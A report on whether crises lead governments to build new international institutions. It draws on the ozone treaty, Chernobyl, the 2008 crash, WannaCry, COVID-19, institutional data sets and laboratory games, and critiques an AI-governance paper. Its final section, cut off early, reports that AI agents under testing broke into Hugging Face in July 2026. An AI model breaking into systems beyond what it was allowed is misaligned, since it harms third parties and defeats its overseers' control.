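The founders of the IMF had little to build on except the Bank for International Settlements, a club of central bankers that the Bretton Woods delegates voted to close. By the 1980s, most cross-border problems already had an international organisation to deal with them. Later crises therefore raise the question of whether a shock leads governments to found new bodies or to do more with existing ones.

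*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* concludes that governments mostly do the latter. It studies the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, and finds that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and forums but rarely create them from scratch. It names four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- Framing: whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that justifies exceptional measures.
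- Legitimate authority: whether a few officials or experts can decide quickly, and whether others accept their right to do so.
- Existing pathways: whether legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures are available to turn decisions into action.
- Aligned incentives: whether the main parties gain enough from a reform to keep it going after the emergency.

The researchers chose their three cases for variety, so the cases cannot show how often crises lead to new international institutions. Two crises outside the case studies, the ozone hole and Chernobyl, preceded binding treaties.

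### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted CFC sprays within a few years. Treaty talks began in 1982, and governments agreed on the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It committed them to do research and exchange data, but did not limit any chemical. The Americans and their allies wanted everyone to ban sprays, as they had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were far from reaching. The governments agreed to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol by 1987.

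Eight weeks later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. On 16 September 1987, 28 months after their paper, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries would halve their CFC use by 1999, and developing countries would have ten more years. Members would also stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out.

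Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole produced the treaty, although the sequence of events suggests it did. Scientists did not yet know what caused the hole, so the delegates agreed not to discuss it and relied on models that predicted a slow loss of ozone worldwide. The researchers who flew through the hole and tied it to CFCs announced their results two weeks after the delegates had finished. Benedick had some reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight, and the delegates still knew about the hole. But the timetable, the main proposals and the forum all predated Farman's paper.

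The rival explanation, that substitutes had become available, is only partly true. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation made them worth producing, and American producers came out in favour of international limits. In 1987 they had almost nothing to sell in place of CFCs, but they now expected to have substitutes soon. They also expected new rules at home, where a lawsuit had given the Environmental Protection Agency a deadline, and preferred international rules that would also bind their European competitors.

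The agency's own estimates show how little the United States had to lose. Cass Sunstein reproduces them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007):

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All members follow the Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States makes the same cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the expected benefit of cutting CFCs came from preventing skin cancer deaths. The figures depend on how much a life is worth and on events a century away, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that large errors would not change the conclusion. Unlike holding a currency steady in 1933, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did.

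The ozone hole mattered more after 1987. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists confirmed that ozone was also falling over populated areas, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In June 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. The prospect of substitutes and the American calculation of costs can explain the 1987 decision to halve CFC use, but the hole better explains the later decision to end it. If Benedick was right, the 1987 treaty counts against the view that major institutions require a crisis.

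### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA on 26 September, five months after the accident. One, which took effect a month later, requires a state to warn others of a nuclear accident. The other sets out how states can ask for and give help.

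The drafters could work quickly because they already had a text to work from. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, IAEA experts had written guidelines on emergency help and reporting accidents, which the agency published in 1984 and 1985. Governments had shown little interest in making them binding. Officials from about sixty countries turned them into two treaties in less than four weeks that summer. This fits the account of attention and supports Chatham House's advice to draft AI agreements before a crisis.

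The duties were limited. A state must report an accident only if the release could matter for radiological safety in another country, and it makes that judgement itself. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. A state asked for help must say whether it can provide any, but it need not do so. The convention on warnings also required states to report little that they could have hidden, since the Swedish detectors had already shown that a large release was hard to conceal.

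*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* describes Chernobyl as forcing cooperation that Cold War tensions had blocked. That is fair for the two conventions, but safety standards took much longer. Some governments asked for binding standards in 1986, and most countries with reactors refused. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments had learned how dangerous many Soviet-designed reactors were. The treaty has no penalties. Members promise to have an independent regulator and to defend their safety record before other members every three years.

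The same pattern recurred after the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns in Japan. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pressed members to upgrade old reactors as well as new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in February 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

### The crash of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. In October the British prime minister and the French president called for a new Bretton Woods. Two months after Lehman's failure, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies held their first summit, in Washington. Their finance ministers had been meeting as the G20 since 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia. In London on 2 April 2009, the leaders promised to triple the IMF's resources to $750 billion and turned the small Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

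The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had more members than the Financial Stability Forum and a broader mandate to monitor the financial system, but its charter creates no legal obligations. The FSB and the Basel Committee both share the premises of the Bank for International Settlements, which stayed open despite the vote to close it. The Basel Committee is a group of bank supervisors founded in 1974 after a German bank failed. In September 2010 its governing body agreed on the core of Basel III, the Committee's third set of rules on how much capital banks must have to absorb losses.

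Under the earlier rules, a bank with $100 billion of assets, adjusted for risk, needed at least $2 billion of common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first. Basel III raised the minimum to $4.5 billion and added a buffer of $2.5 billion, which a bank can use if it limits dividends and bonuses. A $3 billion loss would have wiped out the equity of a bank that held only the old minimum. A bank that held the new minimum and the full buffer would still have $4 billion, leaving it slightly below the new minimum but solvent.

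Banks' capital has risen a good deal since then, so Basel III probably changed their behaviour. But it applies to a bank only if national regulators adopt it, and they can make exceptions. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, was exempt from some of the rules because American regulators had loosened them for medium-sized banks in 2019.

Reform that moved votes between countries was slower. In December 2010, IMF members agreed to shift about 6 per cent of quotas towards emerging economies. The change needed 85 per cent of the votes, so it could not take effect without the United States, where Congress approved it only in December 2015.

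Most countries were not members of any of these bodies. The Basel Committee expanded from 13 countries to 27 countries and territories in 2009, and the FSB included the whole G20, but the two still left out more than 150 states. A UN commission under the economist Joseph Stiglitz proposed a new economic council that would represent every region, but governments never created it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* acknowledges that countries outside the main forums had rules imposed on them.

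The 2008 financial crisis harmed the major economies less evenly than the paper claims. The paper attributes the quick response partly to "symmetric economic harm", with every major economy facing bank failures and frozen credit. But China grew by about 9 per cent in 2009, and no large bank failed in Canada or Australia. China still had reason to cooperate, because it lost export orders and had a large stake in the dollar.

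Scholars also disagree about how much the new arrangements did. In *The System Worked* (2014), Daniel Drezner credits international institutions with keeping trade open and restoring growth faster than in the 1930s. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), Eric Helleiner argues that the decisive help came from the US Federal Reserve, which had lent other central banks about $580 billion through bilateral deals by December 2008, before the FSB existed. He argues that the crisis confirmed American financial power and changed international institutions little.

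### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment in bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 machines within a day and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. A security researcher stopped its spread that evening by registering a web address he had found in its code. The British and American governments later blamed North Korea. The attackers had used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own operations until someone leaked it.

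National governments changed their policies a good deal afterwards. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks and spent more on protecting hospitals. In November 2017 the United States published its rules for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw in its software or keep the flaw secret.

Internationally, states achieved almost nothing. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Its successor was meeting when WannaCry struck, but ended its work six weeks later without a report because several members would not endorse a text on how states may lawfully respond to cyberattacks.

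*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That is only partly right, because the UN talks were under way and a 2001 Council of Europe convention already required its members to criminalize this kind of hacking, though North Korea and Russia had not joined. The paper also credits WannaCry with clarifying that hospitals are off limits, but the norm against attacking critical infrastructure was already two years old.

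Incentives explain more. A state that tells software companies about every flaw it finds loses a tool for spying, while its rivals keep theirs. Nobody can inspect another country's stock of secret flaws without learning what they are, which would make them worthless to that country. WannaCry changed none of this. It also ended quickly, and companies could protect themselves with a free update that Microsoft had released two months before the attack.

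### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. It already had legally binding rules for such emergencies, the International Health Regulations, which its members had rewritten in 2005 after an outbreak of SARS, a related disease. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million.

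The first measures were temporary. In April 2020 the WHO and its partners launched a scheme to buy vaccines for all countries. The scheme delivered nearly two billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023. Rich countries had made their own deals with manufacturers and received most of the early supply.

Permanent changes took years. WHO members amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest level of alert. The South Centre (2025) explains that amendments to the Regulations bind every member that does not reject or reserve against them by a deadline. The changes could therefore take effect without action by 190 legislatures. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, one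 day before the deadline.

#### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members also wanted a separate treaty. They set up a negotiating body in December 2021, and it agreed on a text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared the emergency.

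Companies need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to develop vaccines, and the countries where it appears want a share of those vaccines in return. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers should offer the WHO 20 per cent of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it free. The negotiators postponed the hardest part, the terms of this exchange, to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), states can sign and ratify the Agreement once the Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect after 60 ratifications.

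The annex was due in May 2026 but was still unfinished that November. No state has ratified the Agreement, because none can yet sign it. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, and the Brazilian co-chair said it had made significant progress on both access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will follow between January and March, and members now aim to finish by May 2027.

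The dispute is older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Countries did not agree on a framework until 2011. Under it, manufacturers pay towards the WHO's influenza laboratories and promise some of their vaccine, but it covers only influenza with pandemic potential.

*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the African group entered the ninth round of talks wanting samples and data to stay with countries or regions. Before using the material, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Pakistan, speaking for its region, disputed the view that companies can get genetic sequences anyway, and said that countries will share quickly "when they can see what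 comes back".

This is close to a war of attrition, and COVID-19 made it harder to end. Governments learned from it which of them had manufacturers and which had to wait, so few are unsure how the rules would affect them. A country that expects its companies to find the sequences elsewhere also loses little from delay. Putting off the annex let governments announce an agreement in 2025 but left both sides with the same reasons to hold out.

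#### The United States and the WHO

The United States considers that it left the WHO on 22 January 2026. It has stopped paying, recalled its staff and withdrawn from the organisation's committees (Goodman, *Trump administration completes US’ split from the World Health Organization*, 2026). When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice if it had paid what it owed. It gave notice but still owes at least $260 million. The WHO's chief lawyer told NPR that the other members decide whether the exit takes effect (*The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22*, 2026).

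The WHO's member states have chosen not to decide whether the United States has left. Diplomats preferred to keep "a grey zone", according to AFP's *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises* (2026), and the Assembly of May 2026 did not acknowledge the American withdrawal letter. The law professors Lawrence Gostin and Sam Halabi argue in Al-Ittihad's *«الصحة العالمية» وسياسة «الباب المفتوح»* (2026) that the United States is therefore still a member and need only pay its arrears to return. In practice it takes no part, and it has said it will not join the Pandemic Agreement.

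The American complaint is largely about the pandemic. President Trump first tried to withdraw the United States in 2020, and his order of January 2025 cites the WHO's "mishandling" of COVID-19. Other members had drawn the opposite lesson and agreed in 2022 to raise their fixed contributions in stages, so that the WHO would depend less on voluntary gifts. But the loss of its largest funder outweighed these increases. In Taiwan, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reported that the WHO had cut its budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and had lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it employed at the start of 2025. By May 2026 the organisation had found most of the money it needed for those two years, so its survival is not in immediate doubt.

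### Existing bodies and the speed of agreement

| Crisis | In place beforehand | First permanent agreement | More demanding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Vienna Convention; a plan to negotiate limits | Montreal Protocol, after 28 months | Full phase-out of CFCs, after 61 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA and its guidelines | Conventions on warnings and help, after 5 months | Convention on Nuclear Safety, after 98 months |
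| Lehman's failure, September 2008 | G20 finance ministers, Financial Stability Forum, Basel Committee | FSB, after 7 months | Basel III, after 24 months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | UN expert talks; a convention on cybercrime | None | None |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | WHO and its Regulations | Amended Regulations, after 52 months | Pandemic Agreement, after 64 months; annex unfinished |

Chatham House's finding describes these cases well. Governments negotiated every agreement in the table through a forum that existed before the crisis, and Stiglitz's more ambitious proposal for a new council was not adopted. The FATF's expansion in October 2001 also fits. But "strengthen" is too strong a word for the WHO's case, because it lost its largest member even though it gained new legal powers.

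The finding may also have more to do with the period than with the nature of crises. By 1985 nearly every field had an organisation, so almost any response would have gone through one. In the 1940s governments founded the IMF and the World Bank because the existing body for international finance belonged to central bankers and had no public money to lend. Three cases from finance, computer security and health cannot rule out the possibility that a crisis in a field without a suitable organisation could still produce a new one.

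*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* also claims that responses work best when they can use existing institutions. The evidence is thinner here. In 2020 the WHO had a treaty, thousands of staff and a procedure for declaring emergencies, while in 2008 the Financial Stability Forum had only a tiny secretariat. Yet governments reformed finance much faster than health. Having an existing institution probably helps, but it cannot explain this difference.

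The size of the disaster cannot explain how quickly governments acted either. Chernobyl killed about thirty people within months, though many more may have died later of cancer, and governments agreed on two treaties in five months. COVID-19 killed millions, but governments took more than four years to amend existing rules.

Of the paper's four factors, aligned incentives come closest to explaining the differences. Every state gained from earlier warnings of nuclear accidents, and the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. States that held on to their hacking tools or vaccine doses did better, at least at first, than states that gave them up. In the earlier cases too, agreements mostly failed where states had much to gain by acting alone. Legitimate authority also mattered in 2008, when finance ministers and central bankers could act without new treaties,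 and it was missing when governments disputed the WHO's judgement during the pandemic.

Framing is harder to test, because hindsight affects which events people remember as shared threats. The paper counts COVID-19 as a failure on this factor, citing misinformation and disputes over the virus's origin. But in early 2020 most governments treated the disease as an emergency that justified exceptional measures, and most of those measures were national.

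## Statistical and laboratory evidence

So far, this report has discussed crises that historians thought worth writing about. Registers of international organisations also include obscure cases, and in laboratory games researchers design the crises themselves.

### How researchers count organisations

Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, a widely used data set, covers intergovernmental organisations (IGOs) with at least three member states from 1815 to 2014. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) explains that the project also requires a permanent headquarters or secretariat, regular meetings and a budget. The data set excludes bodies that another organisation set up. The IMF and the World Bank fit this definition, but the Universal Declaration does not. The GATT is a borderline case because its members met regularly but had to borrow their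 staff.

The three-member minimum excludes agreements between two rivals, such as the 1963 hotline. The test ban of the same year had more members but no secretariat, so it does not count either. The dates are also rough because the data set records membership only every five years until 1965. An organisation that opened in 1946 and closed in 1949 could be missing from it entirely.

Singer and Wallace (1970), in *Intergovernmental Organization and the Preservation of Peace, 1816–1964*, compared the amount of war with the number of intergovernmental organisations. More new organisations tended to be founded after periods with more war, but having more organisations did not make later wars noticeably rarer.

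The first result fits the view that crises raise the chance of new institutions, but the evidence is limited. The 149 years of data contain only about thirty five-year periods, and the correlation depends heavily on what governments did after the two world wars. Singer and Wallace also compared only two variables at a time, so their result cannot separate the effect of war from that of other changes in the same years, such as the growth of American power.

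### Foundings since the 1930s

The Union of International Associations' *Foundation dates of international organizations by type* (2011) gives yearly figures and uses much broader criteria. It lists 5,716 intergovernmental entries for the twentieth century, but 2,202 of them are "organizational substitutes", nearly all of which are multilateral treaties. The table below separates these substitutes from organisations and adjusts for the growing number of states, using rounded figures for the middle of each period.

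| Period | New treaties a year | New organisations a year | States | New organisations a year per 100 states | Per 1,000 pairs of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 17.5 | 3.3 | 65 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 1944–1950 | 19.7 | 25.6 | 70 | 37 | 10.6 |
| 1950s | 27.3 | 25.0 | 85 | 29 | 7.0 |
| 1960s | 29.4 | 48.1 | 125 | 38 | 6.2 |
| 1970s | 38.3 | 83.6 | 150 | 56 | 7.5 |
| 1980s | 27.5 | 64.9 | 160 | 41 | 5.1 |
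| 1990s | 32.3 | 97.6 | 185 | 53 | 5.7 |

Governments founded organisations almost eight times as fast in 1944–1950 as in the 1930s, although the number of states had hardly changed. They signed treaties at nearly the same rate in both periods. The Union of International Associations lists 30 new treaties but no new organisations for 1932 and 1933, two of the worst years of the Depression. A severe crisis therefore did not by itself lead governments to found organisations.

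Whether the post-war years were exceptional compared with later decades depends on how one corrects for the number of states. The rate of new organisations per state was higher in the 1970s and the 1990s, but the rate per pair of states was highest in the post-war years. The results differ because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states. Seventy states make 2,415 pairs, and 185 make 17,020. Neither correction is clearly right. A new state gives its neighbours another possible partner for a river commission, but it does not create a need for a second global postal union.

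The post-war figure also exaggerates the number of separate decisions to cooperate. Of the 179 organisations founded in 1944–1950, the register classes 49 as dependent on another body. Once governments had founded the United Nations, its commissions and offices added to the count. Without dependent bodies, the founding rate was about 19 a year in 1944–1950, still far above the 3 a year of the 1930s. By 2010 the register classed 91 of the 179 as dead, inactive or unconfirmed. The early figures may be too low, because the register omits organisations whose founding dates its editors do not know, and short-lived bodies of the 1930s are the most likely to be missing.

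Other upheavals had smaller effects:

- Governments founded about 3 organisations a year in 1907–1913, 1 a year during the First World War and between 5 and 6 a year in 1919–1925. The rate rose after the war, but by much less than it did after 1945.
- The rate was 72 a year in 1970–1972 and 104 a year in 1974–1975, after the oil shock of October 1973, before it fell to 81 a year in 1976–1979. It had already started to rise in 1973, so the oil shock may explain only part of the increase.
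- As the Soviet bloc collapsed, the number rose from 66 in 1988 to 133 in 1992. The great powers had not fought a war, but the balance of power had changed and there were many new states.

This pattern fits a changed distribution of power better than attention or fear. The largest increases followed the victory of 1945 and the end of the Cold War, while the Depression produced none. But the Cold War result depends on how IGOs are defined. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who uses a narrower definition, finds that governments founded fewer IGOs in the late 1980s and 1990s than in the 1960s. Much of the growth in the broader register must therefore come from bodies that her definition excludes.

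### How organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni followed 561 IGOs founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ended by 2015. They lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them ended within a decade. Like Correlates of War, she counts an organisation as ended if it has been inactive for ten years or another organisation has replaced or absorbed it.

That definition includes some endings that few people would call failures. Another body took over the work of 61 of the organisations, and 40 merged with another or became part of one. For example, two European space organisations merged in 1975 to form the European Space Agency. Only 110 ended because members dissolved them, stopped using them or let their treaties expire. That is about a fifth of the IGOs in the data, well below 39 per cent.

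IGOs tend to end around times of geopolitical conflict. Of the IGOs that existed in each decade, 19 per cent ended in the 1910s, 25 per cent in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. In Africa the worst decades were the 1950s and 1960s, when colonial rule was ending. Governments also founded fewer IGOs around the world wars, and the total number fell between 1925 and 1944. The burst of new IGOs after 1944 therefore partly replaced those that had ended in the previous twenty years.

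#### The First World War

Governments founded 48 intergovernmental organizations between 1815 and 1914, and only one had closed by the time the First World War began. Sixteen of the other 47 had ended by 1929, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's table.

| IGOs in 1914 | Number | Ended by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 25 | 4 |
| European | 12 | 9 |
| Technical | 19 | 2 |
| Economic | 10 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 2 |

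She counts every ending up to ten years after the peace settlement as probably caused by the war, so some of the 16 might have ended anyway. But that is unlikely for most of them, given that there was one ending in a century.

The First World War stopped the work of some institutions, including a secretariat that nine countries had founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. The war made travel difficult and cut the secretariat's funding. Governments resumed the task between the wars, and it eventually passed to the World Health Organization after 1948. The crisis destroyed a useful institution whose purpose nobody disputed, and replacing it took decades.

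The telegraph and postal unions survived, as did the commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube. The river commissions had their own ships and broad powers over navigation, so they would have been hard to replace. The victors kept them but changed who controlled them, expelling Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the Danube commission and moving the Rhine commission's headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg, which France had just regained.

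#### Which organisations survive

To estimate which features protect an organisation, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni uses a proportional hazard model. It assumes that an organisation's risk of ending at a given age is a baseline risk for that age, multiplied by a factor for each of its features:

risk at age t = baseline risk at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is a feature, such as the number of members, and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. The estimate for one additional member is −0.032. Since exp(−0.032) is about 0.97, each additional member is associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, and 50 additional members with a risk about 80 per cent lower. But size may be a result of success as well as a cause, because organisations that work well attract members and those that last longer have more time to attract them.

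She concludes that organisations with global membership survive better. Among global organisations, 28 per cent had ended, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. The difference is much larger in her model, where European organisations are about seven times as likely to end as global ones. This estimate deserves less weight for two reasons. First, the differences between regional and global organisations are no longer statistically significant when she counts only dissolution, expiry and disuse, so they may mostly reflect regional bodies merging or being replaced. Second, almost all regional bodies restrict who can join, and her regression table associates restricted membership with a lower risk of ending, although her text reports the opposite.

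The result for subject matter is more stable. In both versions of the model, technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end. Security organisations were more likely than economic ones to end without a successor. For example, nothing replaced the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, when it dissolved in 1991.

A crisis between great powers therefore seems most dangerous to the kind of institution meant to restrain them. The data cannot show whether such institutions worked while they lasted. A commission of coffee exporters counts the same as the United Nations, and an organisation that meets once in ten years counts as surviving even if its strongest members ignore it.

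### Testing hypotheses about agreement

Counts of organisations show when they were founded but leave out most failed negotiations, which scholars of regimes have tried to include. Young had suggested that crises help negotiators, and *Polar Politics*, which he edited with Gail Osherenko in 1993, tested this idea alongside others about power, interests and knowledge. The book applied the same hypotheses to fur seals, Svalbard, polar bears, the ozone layer and Arctic haze (air pollution that drifts north from industrial regions). All of these except Arctic haze led to agreements.

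The cases give little support to the idea that a crisis is necessary. Hunters had depleted the North Pacific fur seals over decades before four governments reached an agreement in 1911. Concern about polar bears also grew gradually, and the Arctic states signed an agreement in 1973 without a sudden collapse in the population. The First World War delayed the Svalbard settlement, and the ozone hole may not have been decisive for the Montreal Protocol.

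Levy and colleagues drew on this work in their survey and gave more weight to individual leaders than to crises. They found that in nearly every successful case one or more people led at a turning point, by using a state's power, by changing how others understood the problem, or by finding a compromise. They also noted that unrelated events can help. In the 1970s, during a period of better relations rather than after a disaster, the Soviet Union wanted to appear cooperative in talks on European security, which helped governments agree on an air pollution convention in 1979.

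The finding about leaders is open to the charge of selection on the outcome unless researchers also count the capable leaders whose negotiations failed.

Levy and colleagues planned a database in which experts would code many regimes in the same way. Helmut Breitmeier, Young and Michael Zürn published results for 23 environmental regimes in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006). Their analysis dealt mainly with what regimes achieve once they exist, and their sample left out the problems on which governments never agreed. In *International Nonregimes* (2007), Radoslav Dimitrov and colleagues proposed studying those problems. Such cases could begin to fill the cell of the earlier table for problems with neither a crisis nor an institution.

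COVID-19 struck every international organisation at about the same time, so researchers could compare how they responded to the same crisis. *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (2021), by Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra, examined dozens of them and found that those with more capable bureaucracies were better able to use the pandemic to expand what they did. This supports the view that crises mostly strengthen existing bodies, and suggests why some benefit more than others. But governments tend to give staff and money to the organisations they already value, so the apparent effect of capacity may partly be an effect of government support. The study also covered only the early response, before disputes over vaccines and samples had shown what states would accept permanently.

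### Laboratory games

In an experiment, the researcher can change the level of danger and leave everything else the same. Manfred Milinski and colleagues did this in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's payments reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

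Each player's fair share was €20. The table compares what a player keeps if everyone pays that share with what a player can expect to keep if nobody pays.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

This result suggests that governments will cooperate more if a crisis convinces them that a risk they had put at 10 per cent is 90 per cent. But half of the groups that faced a 90 per cent risk still failed, although success was worth €16 to each player. Paying nothing can be rational even at that risk, because a player who expects the others to pay nothing cannot reach €120 alone and would waste any payment. The players needed confidence that the others would pay, as well as fear of the loss.

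The players who faced a high risk learned about it from the instructions rather than from a recent disaster. The game therefore tests how people respond to a known danger, which is only part of what a crisis involves. Governments rarely agree on the probability of a real crisis, and they often disagree about whether the next one is likely at all.

#### Uncertainty about the limit

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether groups of ten would cooperate to prevent a catastrophe when they did not know how much they had to contribute. Players could first propose a group target and announce how much they intended to give. Some groups knew that 150 contributions would prevent the catastrophe, while others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Most groups with a known threshold reached it. Groups with an uncertain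 threshold typically made fewer than 100 contributions, too few to prevent the catastrophe wherever the threshold fell.

Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference. The reason becomes clear from a simplified version of the game, in which each contribution costs €1 and a catastrophe costs each of the ten players €15:

1. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has made 149 contributions. One more costs the giver €1 and saves that player €15, so it is worth making.
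2. Now suppose that every threshold from 101 to 200 is equally likely. Once the group has passed 100, one more contribution reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point.
3. That reduction is worth 1 per cent of €15, or €0.15, to the giver. It is worth €1.50 to the group.
4. The contribution costs €1, so the group would gain from it but the giver would lose.

When players know the threshold, each does better by keeping an agreement that the others are keeping, but when the threshold is uncertain, each has a reason to break it. In a 2014 follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated much more when the range of possible thresholds was narrow. A crisis may therefore help states more by showing where the danger lies than by frightening them, but many disasters show only that a danger exists.

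#### Unequal players and rivals

In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues ran a version of the six-player game with a 50 per cent risk and gave some players in some groups a worse start. Half of the equal groups reached the target, compared with a fifth of the unequal ones. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the rates rose to 70 per cent for equal groups and 60 per cent for unequal ones. Without announcements, the equal groups still did much better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, of which one in ten succeeded. But each condition had only ten groups, so chance and small differences in the design can change the rates a great deal.

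Players in these games do not gain from one another's losses, whereas rival states may care about being ahead. Suppose each player in Milinski's game values an outcome as the money they keep minus a fraction w of what the others keep on average. If everyone pays €20 and keeps €20, the outcome is worth 20 − 20w to each player. If nobody pays and the risk is 90 per cent, the expected value is 4 − 4w. Avoiding the disaster is then worth 16 × (1 − w), which is €16 when w is 0 but only €4 when w is 0.75. If w is 1, players care only about their relative position, so a disaster that harms them all equally does not matter to them. No government is likely to be that extreme, but strong rivalry could remove much of the cooperation seen in the games.

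The experimenter also enforces the rules of the games. Players cannot cheat secretly, because the experimenter counts the payments, and they cannot leave. Most disputes about arms control were over enforcement, secret cheating and withdrawal.

Neither Milinski's players nor Barrett and Dannenberg's could found an institution. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach came closer to allowing this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). In each of 30 rounds, their players chose between a group whose members could punish one another and a group whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first, but almost everyone had joined it by the end, because its members cooperated and earned more. The players changed their minds through experience, without a disaster. States can rarely try two arms control agreements side by side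 and move to the one that works better.

### Experiments with voters

A government that wants an international agreement may still need public support, which survey experiments can measure. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, reports an experiment in which people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States compared pairs of climate agreements with randomly chosen terms. Support was higher for agreements that cost households less and for those that included more countries. A survey experiment could also test whether an AI incident changes support for international rules. Researchers would describe the incident to a randomly chosen half of the respondents, then ask everyone about the same treaty.

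Such an experiment would measure what people think a few minutes after reading about an incident, but public attention to an incident fades. It would also reveal little about countries whose leaders do not need voters' consent. Even in a democracy, public support may not decide the outcome. Most Americans wanted a world trade organisation in the late 1940s, but Congress never approved the ITO.

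## AI incidents and the international response so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. More incidents came to light over the next two months, and companies and governments began to respond. By late November less than five months had passed, so these events are an early and incomplete test of whether crises make it easier to build institutions for AI. An advantage over the historical cases is that nobody can choose facts to fit the outcome, because it is not yet known.

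### The incidents

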